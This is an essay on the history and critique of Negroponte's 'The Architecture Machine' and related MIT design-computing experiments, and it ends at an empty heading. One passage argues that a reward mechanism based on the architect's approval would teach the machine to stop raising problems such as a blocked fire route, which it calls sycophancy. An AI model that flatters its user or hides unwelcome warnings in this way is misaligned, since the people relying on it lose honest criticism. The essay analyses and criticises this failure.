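# Nicholas Negroponte's "The Architecture Machine" (1970) and the idea of the machine as design partner

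## Background: the book and the computer as the designer's servant

*The Architecture Machine: Toward a More Human Environment* (1970) is a 153-page illustrated book in which the architect Nicholas Negroponte argued that computers should become partners in design. The MIT Press published it when he was in his mid-twenties and teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Computers could already draw and calculate for architects, but Negroponte wanted one that could also learn from an architect, dispute a decision and work out what the architect wanted. His 1969 article *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines* had previewed the argument and defined an architecture machine as one that can learn about architecture, and perhaps learn how to learn about it, in partnership with a designer. No such machine existed at the time. He dedicated the book "to the first machine that can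 appreciate the gesture", which the historian Molly Wright Steenson used as the title of a 2012 talk at Princeton University.

Negroponte earned his master's degree in architecture at MIT in 1966 and joined the faculty the same year. In 1967 he and Leon Groisser, an engineer who taught structures, the study of how buildings carry their loads, founded the Architecture Machine Group. The laboratory was part of the architecture department but drew half its student researchers from electrical engineering. Steenson, in *The Architecture Machine Group and The Media Lab*, describes it as a response to their dean, Lawrence Anderson, who wanted to weaken the influence of the Beaux-Arts tradition, the French academic training that had shaped American architecture schools. Some accounts put the founding in 1968. At an event that Archinect covered live, Negroponte recalled that the laboratory took five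 or six years to build up and got its name from the book, so perhaps no single year is quite right. In 1985 MIT folded the group into its new Media Lab.

According to Steenson, the group got most of its money over its lifetime from defence research contracts, chiefly with the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Office of Naval Research. Its early funding looked different. In the sequel, *Soft Architecture Machines*, Negroponte (1975) thanked John Entenza, director of the Graham Foundation, as the group's first backer, and described most of its grants as small and overlapping. The Ford Foundation was funding his research in 1969, and a joint Harvard and MIT urban studies centre sponsored the preparation of the manuscript of *The Architecture Machine*. He had written the book in 1968 as an epilogue to three years of experiments, and later compared it to a child's painting,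 saying that the picture came out correctly but the theory was crude.

### The Computer-Aided Design Project

The tools in those experiments had a military origin. MIT's Computer-Aided Design Project worked under three successive US Air Force contracts and, according to its final report, *Investigations in Computer-Aided Design for Numerically Controlled Production* (Ross and Ward, 1968), ran from 1 December 1959 to 3 May 1967. Computer-aided design, or CAD, means using computers to draw, describe, test or generate designs, and the Air Force wanted it for missiles and aircraft. Douglas Ross, the engineer who led the Project, summed up the aim in an internal report as "MORE AIRFORCE PER DOLLAR". Cardoso Llach (2012) quotes the phrase in *Builders of the Vision*, a history of the ideas about design that came out of the Project.

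MIT's Computer-Aided Design Project grew out of work on machine tools. In the early 1950s MIT engineers built a milling machine that took its instructions from punched paper tape, and somebody had to translate each drawing of a part into holes in the tape. By the end of the decade a computer program did most of that translating. The programmers then met with MIT's mechanical engineers to ask whether the computer could be used much earlier, when the designer was still sketching. Steven Coons, the mechanical engineer who became the Project's main theorist of design, told this story in *An Outline of the Requirements for a Computer-Aided Design System* (1963).

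The designer sketched by pointing a stylus called a light pen at a cathode-ray tube, and the computer registered the position. Ivan Sutherland's MIT doctoral thesis described Sketchpad, the program that made the technique famous (Sutherland, 1963). Sutherland worked under Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and was not a member of the Project. But Coons and Ross gave him a good deal of time and advice, and Coons became Sketchpad's best explainer.

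*Computer-Aided Design* (Coons, 1966), an article for a design magazine, describes step by step how a user drew with Sketchpad. The user pointed the pen at the screen and pressed a button marked "draw", and a straight line stretched like a rubber band from the starting point to wherever the pen went. To make a regular hexagon, the user drew any lopsided six-sided figure, drew a circle, moved the six corners onto the circle, ordered the sides to be equal and erased the circle. Orders such as "equal" or "parallel" are called constraints, and Sketchpad offered nineteen kinds. The program kept enforcing a constraint once the user had imposed it, so if someone pulled two joined lines apart, they came back together. The user could also store a finished shape and call up as many copies as the job needed.

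Sketchpad handled only geometry. Its user could make two lines parallel but could not tell the program that a line represented a beam of a certain thickness and material. Alan Blackwell and Kerry Rodden point out in their preface to the electronic edition of Sutherland's thesis that Sketchpad ran on only one customised computer, the TX-2 at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so its influence spread through its ideas.

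The most important idea for architects was that the computer stored a line as a small structure of linked records, whereas a pencil line has no parts. Sutherland later said, in a remark quoted by Cardoso Llach, that pencils and pens "only make dirty marks on paper". Ross called the general scheme for linking records a *plex*, consisting of data, the relations among the data, and an algorithm for interpreting them. For a line from the point (0, 0) to the point (3, 4), the computer keeps one record for each point, holding its coordinates, and one for the line, which refers to the two points. It doesn't need to store the length because it can calculate it: √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the second point moves to (6, 8), the length becomes 10, and every other line that refers to that point moves too.

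Sutherland saw that if the computer held one master description of a building, people could derive from it drawings, lists of materials, labour estimates, floor areas, and simulations of heating and lighting. Cardoso Llach traces today's building information models back to this ambition. Such a description also lets a machine test a design against a rule, which a scanned or traced drawing would not. A machine would need at least this ability to object to an architect's plan.

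### Coons and the "computer slave"

Coons based his view of what the machine should do with the description on an account of how designers work. He described a design as starting with something the designer "feels", a vague assembly of parts. The designer sketches it and keeps, changes or discards pieces by eye. Once the idea is definite enough for rough calculations, their results lead the designer to change the concept, and more exact calculations follow. The designer repeats this cycle many times, stopping when he or she judges the result good enough.

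Cardoso Llach divides the loop into a "creative stage", in which someone makes a representation of the design, and a "mechanical stage" of testing it for properties such as stress and performance. Coons's 1963 paper makes the same division without using those labels. Coons pictured the designer at a console, sketching with the light pen and "commanding the computer slave to refine the sketch into a perfect drawing". The designer would then order an analysis of strength or of the clearances between parts, change the concept and order another analysis. In a 1966 lecture, Coons called computers and automatic machine tools "perfect slaves".

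The word grates, but the case behind it is a good one. It began from the engineering office as Coons knew it. A few engineers did highly creative work at the start of a job, and then a great many draftsmen and technicians spent a long time on the rest. A detail draftsman, he thought, did nothing creative whatever. Even stress analysis, which takes real intellectual effort, he counted as uncreative unless it called for new mathematics. People had therefore already split the work in two, and the machine would simply take over the dull part. (He did not discuss what would become of the draftsmen.)

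He also thought this division of work matched human abilities. In the 1966 article, he observed that nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers without pencil and paper, yet a mathematician can hold the whole strategy of a proof in the head. So even mathematics has a part that people do well and a part that is "mechanical and therefore should be done by machine". The designer would still have work to do while the machine ran. A computer might spend hours trying to satisfy contradictory conditions that the designer had imposed without noticing the conflict, and a person watching the screen could see the problem and step in.

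Designs would also improve, because engineers who no longer had to do calculations by hand would use more accurate models and rely less on past experience, which was thin in new fields. They could reuse stored parts, and some day call up last year's car on the screen and turn it into this year's with a few strokes of the pen. Coons estimated that computer time cost about ten dollars a minute, far too much to leave a machine idle while somebody thought. The new practice of time-sharing made the expense look manageable by switching one computer so rapidly among thirty, forty or a hundred users that each seemed to have it alone.

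In a few hours at the TX-2, Coons used Sketchpad to set up and solve five separate problems. He built a figure that behaved as a cubic equation, so that moving one value with the pen gave the other, and constructed the general second-degree curve. He also loaded a pin-jointed frame and read off how far it bent, watched a mechanical linkage move, and mapped the flow of an ideal fluid. He noted that a special program for any one of these problems would have been useless for the other four. The results were strong evidence for a general drawing system, but weaker evidence for the same paper's claim that the architect's general problems are the same as the machine designer's, because geometry or physics could confirm the answers to all five. Coons offered no architectural trial. An architect laying out flats also has loads to check, but there is no formula for checking much of what makes the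 flats pleasant or miserable to live in.

Coons's "slave" was more than a calculator. He considered and rejected filling the computer with a large library of ready-made routines, because designers would always want something the library lacked. Part of designing, he wrote, is inventing new ways to design. He preferred a few very general routines that designers could modify for themselves, in their own language and with their own diagrams. He was also happy to let the program guess. When a user told Sketchpad to join two lines, it would pick one way of joining them, and the user could accept it or ask for another. Coons likened this to reinforcement, the psychologists' term for shaping behaviour by its consequences. Negroponte would use much of this. But in Coons's account the designer did all the modifying and correcting, and when he called design "a learning process" he meant that the designer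 learned, by finding out what the problem was.

### Where Negroponte parted company

Members of the Project took part of their view of people and machines from J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis," which Cardoso Llach singles out as a particular influence on them. Biologists use "symbiosis" for unlike organisms that live in close association, and Licklider applied the word to a partnership in which computers would aid human thinking. Coons stressed the differences between the partners, arguing that each should do the work it was suited to and that together they would achieve more than they could separately. Negroponte, who also counted Licklider's paper as a milestone in his own thinking, put more emphasis on the close association and expected each partner to change the other.

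Negroponte knew Coons's version firsthand. In the spring of 1966 he took Coons's course in computer-aided design, which taught methods Coons had developed for describing three-dimensional shapes and the matrix mathematics for drawing them in perspective. Coons was also his student adviser. Negroponte adopted the same kind of equipment as the Project and much of its outlook. URBAN5, the early design program he built with Groisser, had a cathode-ray screen, a keyboard and a light pen, and he shared Coons's distrust of packaged routines.

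Negroponte rejected a division of labor that left computers only the clerical work. In his 1969 article, he granted that they were "formidable clerks" that could relieve designers of dull and repetitious work. But he argued that most computer-aided design only gave architects faster and more fashionable ways of doing what they already did. He thought their existing methods were not working, so a computer that carried them out perfectly would produce more bad buildings.

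At Coons's console the person decides when to call for an analysis and what to do with the result. The machine has no part in either decision, or in judging whether the designer is attempting the right thing. Negroponte abandoned this arrangement in the 1970 book. In a passage quoted in Steenson's blog post *Misfits and architecture machines*, he wrote that the designer would no longer be the only judge of when the machine had something to contribute. He was blunter in *Soft Architecture Machines*, where he proposed to "sidestep the typical partitioning of labor" under which machine and man each do what they are good at. He apparently had no quarrel with Coons himself, who wrote the introduction to one of that book's chapters. Negroponte replaced the model of master and slave with one of two professionals who happen to be good friends. The acid test, he wrote, would be whether he could have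 the same relation with a machine that he had with Leon Groisser, whom he thanked for unreserved criticism and for counterbalancing his wild fantasies.

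## Negroponte's case for a machine that learns and argues

A colleague like Groisser can tell when a rule doesn't fit the job in hand. Negroponte thought that a design machine without this ability would do harm, and his argument began with a complaint about architects. In the 1969 article, he wrote that they could not handle large problems, which were too complex, and ignored small ones, which were too individual and, to them, trivial. Planning a city district would be a large problem, and working out where one family wants its kitchen would be a small one. He cited an estimate from John Eberhard's 1968 article in the journal of the American Institute of Architects that design professionals had a hand in under 5 percent of American housing and under 1 percent of the urban environment, and he blamed the two failures together for these low figures.

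The figure doesn't show what Negroponte wanted it to, because a family may buy a builder's standard house simply for its low price, however well architects understand kitchens. But the complaint does explain why he wanted a machine that would respond to small, changing facts about each resident while keeping the city coherent. *Design-for-Empowerment-for-Design* (Vardouli, 2012) quotes his hope in the 1970 book that such machines would even "oversee the urban rights of individuals".

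Negroponte thought faster drafting would only multiply bad buildings. Other researchers hoped that computer graphics would free architects for the work they loved, but he thought this pointless unless the machine could also learn what was relevant. In *Soft Architecture Machines* he made the same complaint about government research into building technology, which he accused of finding ways of "building the same junk cheaper and faster". His evidence that architects' usual methods failed was thin. Eberhard's figure measures how little architects build, not how badly. Speed can also improve a design. An architect who can check the winter shadows of six schemes in an afternoon may choose a better one without changing any other habit. Negroponte's argument is strongest when the habit itself is the problem, as when a housing office puts the same block on every site.

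His argument from context is much better. In a passage from the 1970 book, quoted in *Misfits and architecture machines*, he calls any design rule "tenuous, if not subversive" when it is applied out of context or regardless of context. He later argued that following any rule blindly will be disastrous in some situation, and that nobody can identify the context just by listing the surroundings. He borrowed an example from Avery Johnson, a researcher whose work on dialogue he followed. "Get undressed" means one thing in a doctor's office and another in the back seat of a car, but the office and the car are only the setting, while the context is what the words mean to the people there.

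Negroponte contrasted this view with that of Jay Forrester, who simulated cities by computer and wanted a single model that would suit New York, Calcutta, West Berlin or a gold rush camp with different parameters. Negroponte doubted that parameters could capture a culture. Architects also work with missing information, since no client's brief contains everything they need, and they fill the gaps with research, experience, guesswork and sometimes whim. He thought the designer of a bottle opener doesn't have this problem, because an opener works equally well on foreign and domestic beer.

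Negroponte went too far when he denied that architecture has any truths. A given concrete beam will carry the same load in Boston as in Calcutta. But many rules work in some settings and not in others. For example, giving every bedroom its own door to the corridor suits a house full of lodgers, but may not suit parents with a new baby.

It follows that somebody has to judge when a rule applies, but not that the machine has to. At Coons's console, the designer supplied the context by choosing which analysis to order from the "slave". Negroponte answered that a machine that didn't understand what it was aiding would be injurious. That is too strong for a program that checks beams. It is more convincing to say that a machine that waits for orders can find only the mistakes the designer already suspects. How much this matters depends on how often architects make mistakes they would never have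 thought to check for, and Negroponte gave no estimate.

### The sceptics

If recognising context takes intelligence, the plan depends on whether a computer can be intelligent. Negroponte cited two writers who doubted this, Mortimer Taube and Hubert Dreyfus, but discussed them only briefly. He cited Dreyfus in a footnote, and remarked that the idea of speaking with a machine that sees you was offensive to Taube and obvious to Marvin Minsky, a leader of artificial intelligence research at MIT.

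Taube, a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy, published *Computers and Common Sense* in 1961. *Mortimer Taube’s Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) describes the book's attack on the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hoped would imitate human problem-solving in many fields. Taube objected that the program's abstract rules worked in controlled settings but had little to do with how people solve problems, which depends on context. He also wrote that science becomes "indistinguishable from superstition" once scientists accept an explanation merely because nothing forbids its being true. This complaint applies with some force to the 1969 article, which argues largely from what machines might one day do.

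The philosopher Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the field's record in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, and found early success followed by stagnation. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Dreyfus attributed the trouble to three human abilities that he thought digital programs lacked. People are dimly aware of factors they haven't spelled out, which he called fringe consciousness. They separate what is essential from what is accidental. They also tolerate ambiguity, which The New York Review of Books illustrated with how a listener ignores a meaning that a word would have in another setting.

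An architect does all three when looking over a site. Dreyfus counted context itself among the kinds of information that nobody could program, because of what he called "the threat of circularity". On a floor plan, for example, a narrow room next to a kitchen is probably a pantry, but the reader may have recognised the kitchen only because of the pantry.

Both sceptics agreed with Negroponte that fixed rules break down when the context changes. They concluded that computers could not do the work, while he concluded that computers would have to learn their rules from experience. Dreyfus's own survey gives some support to Negroponte's idea, reporting that Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion after improvements that included a learning program. But a housing scheme doesn't end with an undisputed result, as every game of checkers does.

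Seymour Papert, who was working with Negroponte on machine vision, answered Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He made fun of the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert said he was disputing the quality of Dreyfus's arguments and did not care about the conclusions, which any taxi driver already believed. His criticism may be fair to Dreyfus, but it gave an architect no reason to expect a machine that understood context.

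Negroponte's allies also had doubts about learning. Minsky thought it more productive to work out how people understand what they are told, and to put knowledge into the machine directly. By 1975 Negroponte conceded that the learning approach had lost credibility because it had produced very few results. He stayed with it because he did not believe built-in knowledge could explain how someone appreciates a joke.

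### Five parts and a telephone line

Negroponte adapted the story of the monkeys at typewriters, imagining a group of monkeys whose random doodles would eventually include the plans of every great building. Along the way they would also produce Levittown, the mass-produced American suburb. To reach a solution in reasonable time, a machine has to start with some structure, and he proposed five parts. In the article he describes what each would do but gives no program for any of them. Parking was one of his examples of a recurring problem, so an imaginary architect who designs small blocks of flats, each with a car park, can show how the parts would fit together.

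The *heuristic mechanism* would deal with problems the machine had not met before. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search without guaranteeing a solution. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the digits. A sensible rule of thumb is to start with a column that repeats a letter, such as O + E = O. This column works only if E is 0 or 9, which eliminates four-fifths of the assignments. Negroponte wanted the mechanism to start with almost no rules and learn them in the architect's office. For its first car park, the machine would draw on a similar problem, perhaps a delivery yard from an earlier job, and propose straight rows with an entrance on the quieter street.

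After several such jobs the *rote apparatus* would take over, which stores a situation together with a response. Suppose the architect keeps getting flat sites that need twenty spaces and settling on two rows of ten facing each other across an aisle. With spaces 2.5 metres wide and 5 metres deep and a 6-metre aisle, the car park measures 25 by 16 metres. The machine would file that layout under "flat site, twenty cars" and retrieve it the next time. Negroponte expected this part to come with a small stock of ready answers.

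The *conditioning device* would turn the stored answer into a habit. He compared it with Pavlov's dog, in that a familiar event sets off the response with no search of memory. When our architect entered a flat site and twenty cars, the double row would appear. The habit would last until it failed, say on a triangular site where the rows don't fit. The response would then fade, and another part of the machine would take over the problem.

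Unlike these parts, the *reward selector* was meant to tell a good car park from a bad one. It initiates no actions itself, but keeps whichever ones please the "teacher". Negroponte took the idea from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals with rewards. If the architect smiles at the double row and frowns at a diagonal one, the selector keeps the double row. The teacher could also be the flats' residents, who might dislike carrying their shopping across the aisle, or some apparatus that oversees many designers.

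The fifth part, a *forgetting convenience*, would let old knowledge lose its importance and finally disappear. Negroponte called this "exponential forgetting" and gave no figures, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a stored layout has a weight of 1 each time the architect uses it, and loses 20% of its current weight with every later job that doesn't use it. After *n* such jobs in a row the weight is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.33 after five jobs, 0.11 after ten and 0.09 after eleven. If the machine deletes anything below 0.1, it deletes the layout at the eleventh job. A layout that is used in every third job never falls below 0.64.

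Forgetting based on disuse can discard useful knowledge and keep obsolete knowledge. A clever layout for steep sites, needed once in fifteen jobs, would vanish before the architect wanted it again. A layout that a new law banned yesterday would keep its full weight if the architect had used it last week. Negroponte saw that time and irrelevance are separate reasons to forget, and he mentioned building innovations that make whole bodies of knowledge obsolete, but a formula based on disuse accounts only for time.

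All five parts would sit in the architect's office, in a machine with its own memory that worked 24 hours a day for one designer. A larger "parent" machine elsewhere would serve all the local ones by telephone line. The local machine would call it for bursts of computing power, for reference material such as product catalogues, zoning laws and population figures, and to reach other architects and their machines. In the parking example, the local machine might receive an updated city requirement of fifteen spaces instead of twenty. The parent could also, in principle, correct a machine that had picked up one architect's bad habits. Negroponte listed an "overviewing apparatus" among the possible teachers, but did not say whose taste it would follow.

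He wanted all this to make the machine *adaptable*, which he distinguished from *flexible*. A flexible system lets its user extend a fixed set of operations. An architect might write a parking routine in a special programming language and add it to a personal library, but Negroponte called such routines "no less rigid" than ready-made ones in the 1970 book, as quoted by Cardoso Llach. An adaptable system would change its own methods to suit a new problem or person. Cardoso Llach objects that Negroponte never discussed how to achieve this, and calls adaptability a black box.

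The five parts of the 1969 article sketch an answer to the objection but don't remove it, because nearly all of them require the machine to recognise that one situation resembles another. The heuristic mechanism borrows from "apparently similar" problems, and the rote apparatus has to detect when a problem has recurred. Deciding whether two sites are alike in the ways that matter raises the same question of context.

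### Learning to see what an architect wants

Part of Negroponte's answer was to give the machine eyes. A machine that receives only what its user types cannot easily detect what the user has left out. If it could see for itself, it would have its own information with which to "challenge and to question". Direct sight would also avoid the loss of information as it passes through the architect's eyes, brain and hands to the machine.

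Negroponte held that a machine needs three things to form an image of a designer or a design problem: an *event*, such as a sight, a sound or a touch; a *manifestation*, which measures the event in suitable units; and a *representation*, which puts the measurements into a form the machine can process. When a camera points at a model made of blocks, the light entering the lens is the event, the brightness readings are the manifestation, and a list of blocks and their positions is the representation.

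The same scheme can describe a designer's behaviour. If an architect rubs out one wall four times, the machine could count the erasures and record the wall as unsettled. It still wouldn't know whether the architect was worried about noise, cost or the view, and the three terms provide no way to find out.

Researchers had already begun work on machine vision. Oliver Selfridge's program Pandemonium used many small detectors, called demons, each for one local feature of an image. Minsky and Papert had since shown that a machine needs some general observations as well as local ones. For instance, one corner of a plan does not show whether a courtyard is closed on all sides.

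Anthony Platt was working with Papert, Groisser and Negroponte on a device that would look at simple block models. The work was one of four experiments intended to lead to an actual architecture machine. The machine was to scan ten models in turn, each the solution to a simple written problem, try to recognise each one, and extract whatever probabilities, patterns and intentions it could. The researchers would then give it an eleventh problem with no model, and it would have to produce its own solution. Negroponte expected the result to use the same vocabulary of forms as the first ten, and admitted that such a machine would be "more of a mannerist than a student".

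The experiment reversed the usual approach. Most researchers at the time gave a computer a list of criteria and asked for a form that met them. Negroponte thought that putting criteria into words already narrowed the goals, because people tend to describe a problem in terms of the solution they have in mind. A client who asks for a bigger window has ruled out a skylight, perhaps without meaning to. Negroponte wanted the machine to take a finished form and work back to the criteria behind it, which might include intentions the designer had never stated. The machine could then learn from those criteria and someday generate new forms.

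Working backwards is harder, because many intentions can lead to the same form. An architect may push a block to the north edge of a site to leave sun in the garden, to avoid a buried pipe, or because the last client liked it there. Ten examples would not distinguish between these reasons unless the researchers chose them very carefully. Even if the problems differed in only eight yes-or-no respects, such as whether the site is steep or the road noisy, there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible problems, and the machine would have seen ten. It would have to guess the rest from assumptions that somebody had built in. Negroponte later wondered whether a machine that could recognise a pile of cubes would be any closer to recognising a Swiss chalet in a pasture.

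### Persuasion, authorship and the "bootlicker"

Conversation could narrow the guesses. In the 1970 book Negroponte imagined a dialogue so close that ideas would come only from "mutual persuasion and compromise", and neither party could have reached them alone. In the parking example, the machine might object that twenty spaces leave no room for a garden. The architect might answer that the flats are for students, few of whom have cars, and the machine would then drop to eight spaces and record the reason. Each would have changed the other's proposal. But Negroponte also called the dialogue "exclusive", which is an odd quality to want in a machine that was supposed to look after residents, because it leaves the students out of the conversation.

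Negroponte went further and argued that the machine could deserve credit for a solution. If a designer gives a machine step-by-step instructions, the solution is the designer's. If the instructions only tell the machine how to look for a method, it is unclear whose solution it is. And if the machine can find "a method of finding a method of solution", he wrote, the answer probably belongs to the machine. For the car park, the designer would type in the position of every space in the first case, supply a procedure that searches for ways to pack the spaces in the second, and leave the machine to invent such procedures in the third. He expected the machine's creativity to become as separate from the designer's initiative as our actions are from our grandparents' teaching.

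The comparison is weak. Grandparents don't approve or reject each decision an adult makes, and the reward selector would give the architect exactly that power. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the dialogue, because an idea that neither party could have had alone should belong to both. Cardoso Llach adds that talk of a machine that learns by itself draws attention away from the people who designed it. Somebody would have chosen what the camera measured, which ready answers the rote apparatus came with and how fast it forgot, and these choices would all affect the car park.

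Negroponte also asked for a machine that would be "ethical". He did not define the word, but referred readers to an essay on the circuitry of ethical robots by Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of the mathematical study of nerve cells. He came closest to explaining what being ethical would require when he discussed the reward selector. He warned that it "must not make a machine the minion or bootlicker of bad design", and called its design crucial because "bad architecture could escalate as easily as good design".

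Negroponte wanted a machine that would argue with him, but his own mechanism would train it to stop arguing. The selector keeps whatever pleases the architect, including the machine's silence about problems. Suppose the machine points out that a car park blocks the fire engine's route, and the architect is annoyed. The selector cannot detect that the annoyance was unjustified, so the machine becomes a little less likely to raise the matter again. After enough of these exchanges, it would have learned to flatter, a fault that AI researchers now call sycophancy.

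He suggested two protections. The selector should evaluate, or at least observe, the designer's goals as well as the results, so that it could notice when an architect who had asked for safe access was pleased with a plan that blocked it. This would help when architects abandoned their stated goals, but not when their goals were bad from the start. He also proposed simulations that would test any design without the designer's knowledge. These would give the machine a basis for judgement that did not depend on anyone's mood, at least for things a simulation can measure, such as fire routes and daylight. Secrecy might also stop the architect from designing to pass the test. However, secret testing is a strange way to treat a partner, and it differs from the unreserved criticism that Groisser presumably gave Negroponte in person.

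## What was built, and the case against the partner

URBAN5 was the group's first program that could object to an architect's plan. Negroponte and Groisser started it in 1966 with joint sponsorship from MIT and IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center. The user typed in English, drew with the light pen and built a scheme out of ten-foot cubes. The console also had a button marked "PANIC". According to Cardoso Llach, the program treated each typed sentence as a geometric or spatial constraint, calculated a response and displayed it as an arrangement of cubes. If it could not match the words to a response, it asked for more detail. If constraints clashed, it displayed a polite alert, such as "Ted, many conflicts are occurring".

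The stated aim was to find out whether ordinary language suited conversation between designers and computers. Cardoso Llach sees a resemblance to Eliza, the program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. Eliza matched patterns in what people typed and returned stock phrases like a psychotherapist's, and people briefly felt they were talking to a person. URBAN5's alerts, however, came from checking the design against rules. Suppose Ted types that every bedroom needs an outside wall and later surrounds one bedroom with other cubes. The program can work out that this is a conflict, so its alert is correct even if the English is stilted, but only because Ted typed the rule.

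Negroponte criticized URBAN5 harshly. In the 1970 book he wrote that it had "inexhaustibly printed garbage", and that it suggested true dialogue, evolution and intelligence but was "none of these". According to *Misfits and architecture machines*, he blamed its primitive dialogue and its inability to adapt. Vardouli reports two further complaints from a collection Negroponte edited in 1975. URBAN5 accepted only explicit statements, and its cubes imitated a student fashion for building unit by unit, as in Habitat, the Montreal housing made of stacked concrete boxes. The second complaint matters more than it may seem to, because the cubes built a style into URBAN5 and an architect who wanted a curved wall could not propose one.

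### Seek and the gerbils

After URBAN5, the group assembled a computer and called it the Architecture Machine, so the name refers to both the theory and the hardware. Its attachments included sketching tablets, a camera on wheels called Grope and a robot arm called Seek. Seek was shown in the 1970 exhibition *Software* at the Jewish Museum in New York. The arm moved above a Plexiglas pen of live gerbils and picked up small metal-plated blocks with an electromagnet. Steenson's description, which an interviewer put to Negroponte in *Terms and Conditions* (2019), gives 400 blocks, while Closed Worlds' exhibition page, *SEEK*, gives 500.

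The computer stored a plan of where the blocks should be. When the gerbils knocked them out of place, the arm detected the mismatch, and the program either corrected the disturbance or amplified it. The idea behind amplifying it, Guy Weinzapfel told Vardouli, was that gerbils might rearrange their surroundings to their liking, and a machine could observe this and help. Weinzapfel, who managed projects for the group, attributed this idea to Negroponte and said the gerbils turned out not to "have a clue what they are doing."

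Even with cleverer animals, Seek would have had trouble distinguishing deliberate changes from accidental ones. A pressure sensor gives the same reading for a block two inches out of place whether a gerbil moved it on purpose or knocked it by accident.

The gerbils did badly. Closed Worlds cites an editorial by the critic Thomas Hess, who wrote that they at first rode on the arm and carved paths through the blocks without nesting in them. Later they huddled together, and Hess compared them to shipwreck victims after a month in an open boat. Steenson writes that Seek "tended to kill the gerbils". When the interviewer raised this in 2019, Negroponte replied that he had just seen his old book again for the first time in a long while. According to Closed Worlds, the group published no results on what the machine had learned, so Seek is evidence of little more than a robot's ability to react to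 unplanned events.

Critics at the time dismissed *Software* as a technical and aesthetic disaster, as McCray recounts in *Art Out of Order* (2022). But the reviewer in Studio International's *New York commentary* (1970) thought Seek was one of the most powerful exhibits and called its questions "urgently significant". The reviewer disagreed with the curator, Jack Burnham, about what Seek tested. Burnham presented it as a way to learn how people adjust to a changing environment, while the reviewer thought it showed how a computer adjusts when its own environment changes. The reviewer's interpretation seems right, and it exposes a flaw in the design. Negroponte wanted surroundings that would suit their occupants, but the program measured only where the blocks were, not whether the gerbils were any better off.

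### The Hessdorfer experiment

*The Architecture Machine* describes the Hessdorfer experiment, in which three Black men from a poor district of Boston sat at a keyboard and printer and answered questions about their "urban needs". They believed they were corresponding with a machine, but one of the researchers was typing the other half of the conversation from elsewhere.

Negroponte was pleased that the men "did not type uncalled-for remarks", and argued that they had engaged with the machine in a way they would not have with a white planner or politician. Because a person did all the understanding, the experiment could show only that people would talk to something they took for a machine, not that a machine could understand them. To establish that a machine draws people out better than a planner does, the researchers would have needed more than three conversations, and a planner asking the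 same questions. Politeness is also an odd measure of success, because a resident who tells the city exactly what is wrong with the neighbourhood may type something the city considers uncalled for.

Cardoso Llach objects that Negroponte treated the machine as neutral when it served to hide the researchers and, "quite specifically, their whiteness". The researchers had chosen the district and the men, and they decided what to ask next. The men thought they were communicating without a planner involved, but a researcher was reading everything they wrote.

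He also makes a wider charge of "prescribing participation". Researchers decide that a community should have a voice, then build the one channel through which it may speak. People at the top have set up a process that is supposed to come from below. Worse, he argues, it implies that these people could not take part in politics at all without the technology. He finds the same pattern in One Laptop per Child, Negroponte's later project to give small computers to poor children.

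The charge fits the Hessdorfer experiment well, since the men could answer questions but had no say in the purpose of the exercise. But it goes too far as a general rule. Somebody also writes the agenda for a public meeting, and the meeting can still be worth attending if the people who come can change the agenda. So the test for an architecture machine would be whether its users could change what it asked about and how it described their homes.

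Negroponte's aims are a fair reply to this criticism. He argued in the 1969 article that a machine that learned had a better chance of being relevant. A machine that really learned from residents could move away from its makers' assumptions. In *Soft Architecture Machines* he insisted that he was the best architect for his own needs and did not want a "paternalistic human or mechanical architect" dictating to him. He wanted an understanding friend, preferably one who would share the risks. The word "mechanical" shows that he saw the danger of a paternalistic machine himself. By 1975, as Cardoso Llach acknowledges, he had also admitted that the early experiments were naive.

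This answers the suspicion that Negroponte wanted to manage people, but not the objection that his machines managed them anyway, because none learned enough to become independent of its makers. His later remarks don't help the defence much. In 2019 he said that participation had occupied the group for only a couple of years, and that his work was "less about democracy and more about making common". Weinzapfel remembered him as uninterested in social politics but deeply interested in what might be called the politics of computers.

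### Doing without the architect

In the same 1975 collection, Negroponte explained that he had changed his approach. Because artificial intelligence was still distant, he proposed "removing the architect as opposed to emulating him", at least for houses. *Soft Architecture Machines* develops this proposal. He finished writing it in 1972, but it did not appear until 1975, and he and his publisher admitted that computerised typesetting caused most of the delay.

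The book describes a "design amplifier", a machine that would help residents plan their own homes. The resident would draw a rough sketch, and the machine would infer from it which rooms should adjoin. It would also infer something about the resident from the way he or she drew. Vardouli explains that the machine would need three models: one of the user, one of the user's idea of the machine, and one of what the user thought the machine believed about him or her. If a resident drew a very small kitchen, the first model might record that she seldom cooks. The second might record that she thinks the program can handle only small rooms, in which case the drawing wouldn't show how often she cooks. The third might record that she thinks the program believes she never cooks, and that she has given up correcting it. The final chapter imagines intelligent rooms, one of which might giggle at a funny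 gesture.

The group programmed something simpler. Yona Friedman, a Paris architect who had impressed Negroponte, wanted to remove the architect as middleman, partly because the residents bear the risk of a bad design. Between 1973 and 1975 Friedman supervised a project at MIT to turn his method into a program called YONA, for "Your Own Native Architect". The user would list the rooms of a house and say which ones should connect. The user or the machine would arrange the rooms in a diagram with no crossing lines, then give each one a size and shape.

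Friedman was unconvinced. He told Vardouli in 2012 that he had tested one of Negroponte's conversational programs by deliberately making the sort of mistakes ordinary people make, and that it "got simply mad". Nobody could find out why, because the computer had kept no record. When the group brought in members of the public, the machine went too fast for them to plan with it. This is one man's memory after nearly forty years, but the fault it describes is serious, since an architect who misunderstands a client can usually go back over the conversation and find where it went wrong.

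Vardouli's more basic criticism is that Negroponte's proposed system and Friedman's both reduced a home to a graph, with points for rooms and lines for the connections between them. A graph can record that the kitchen opens onto the dining room, but it can't record a wish to smell bread from the stairs unless somebody translates that wish into a connection. These systems did poorly on the test of whether users can change how the machine represents their homes.

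### Handel's alternative

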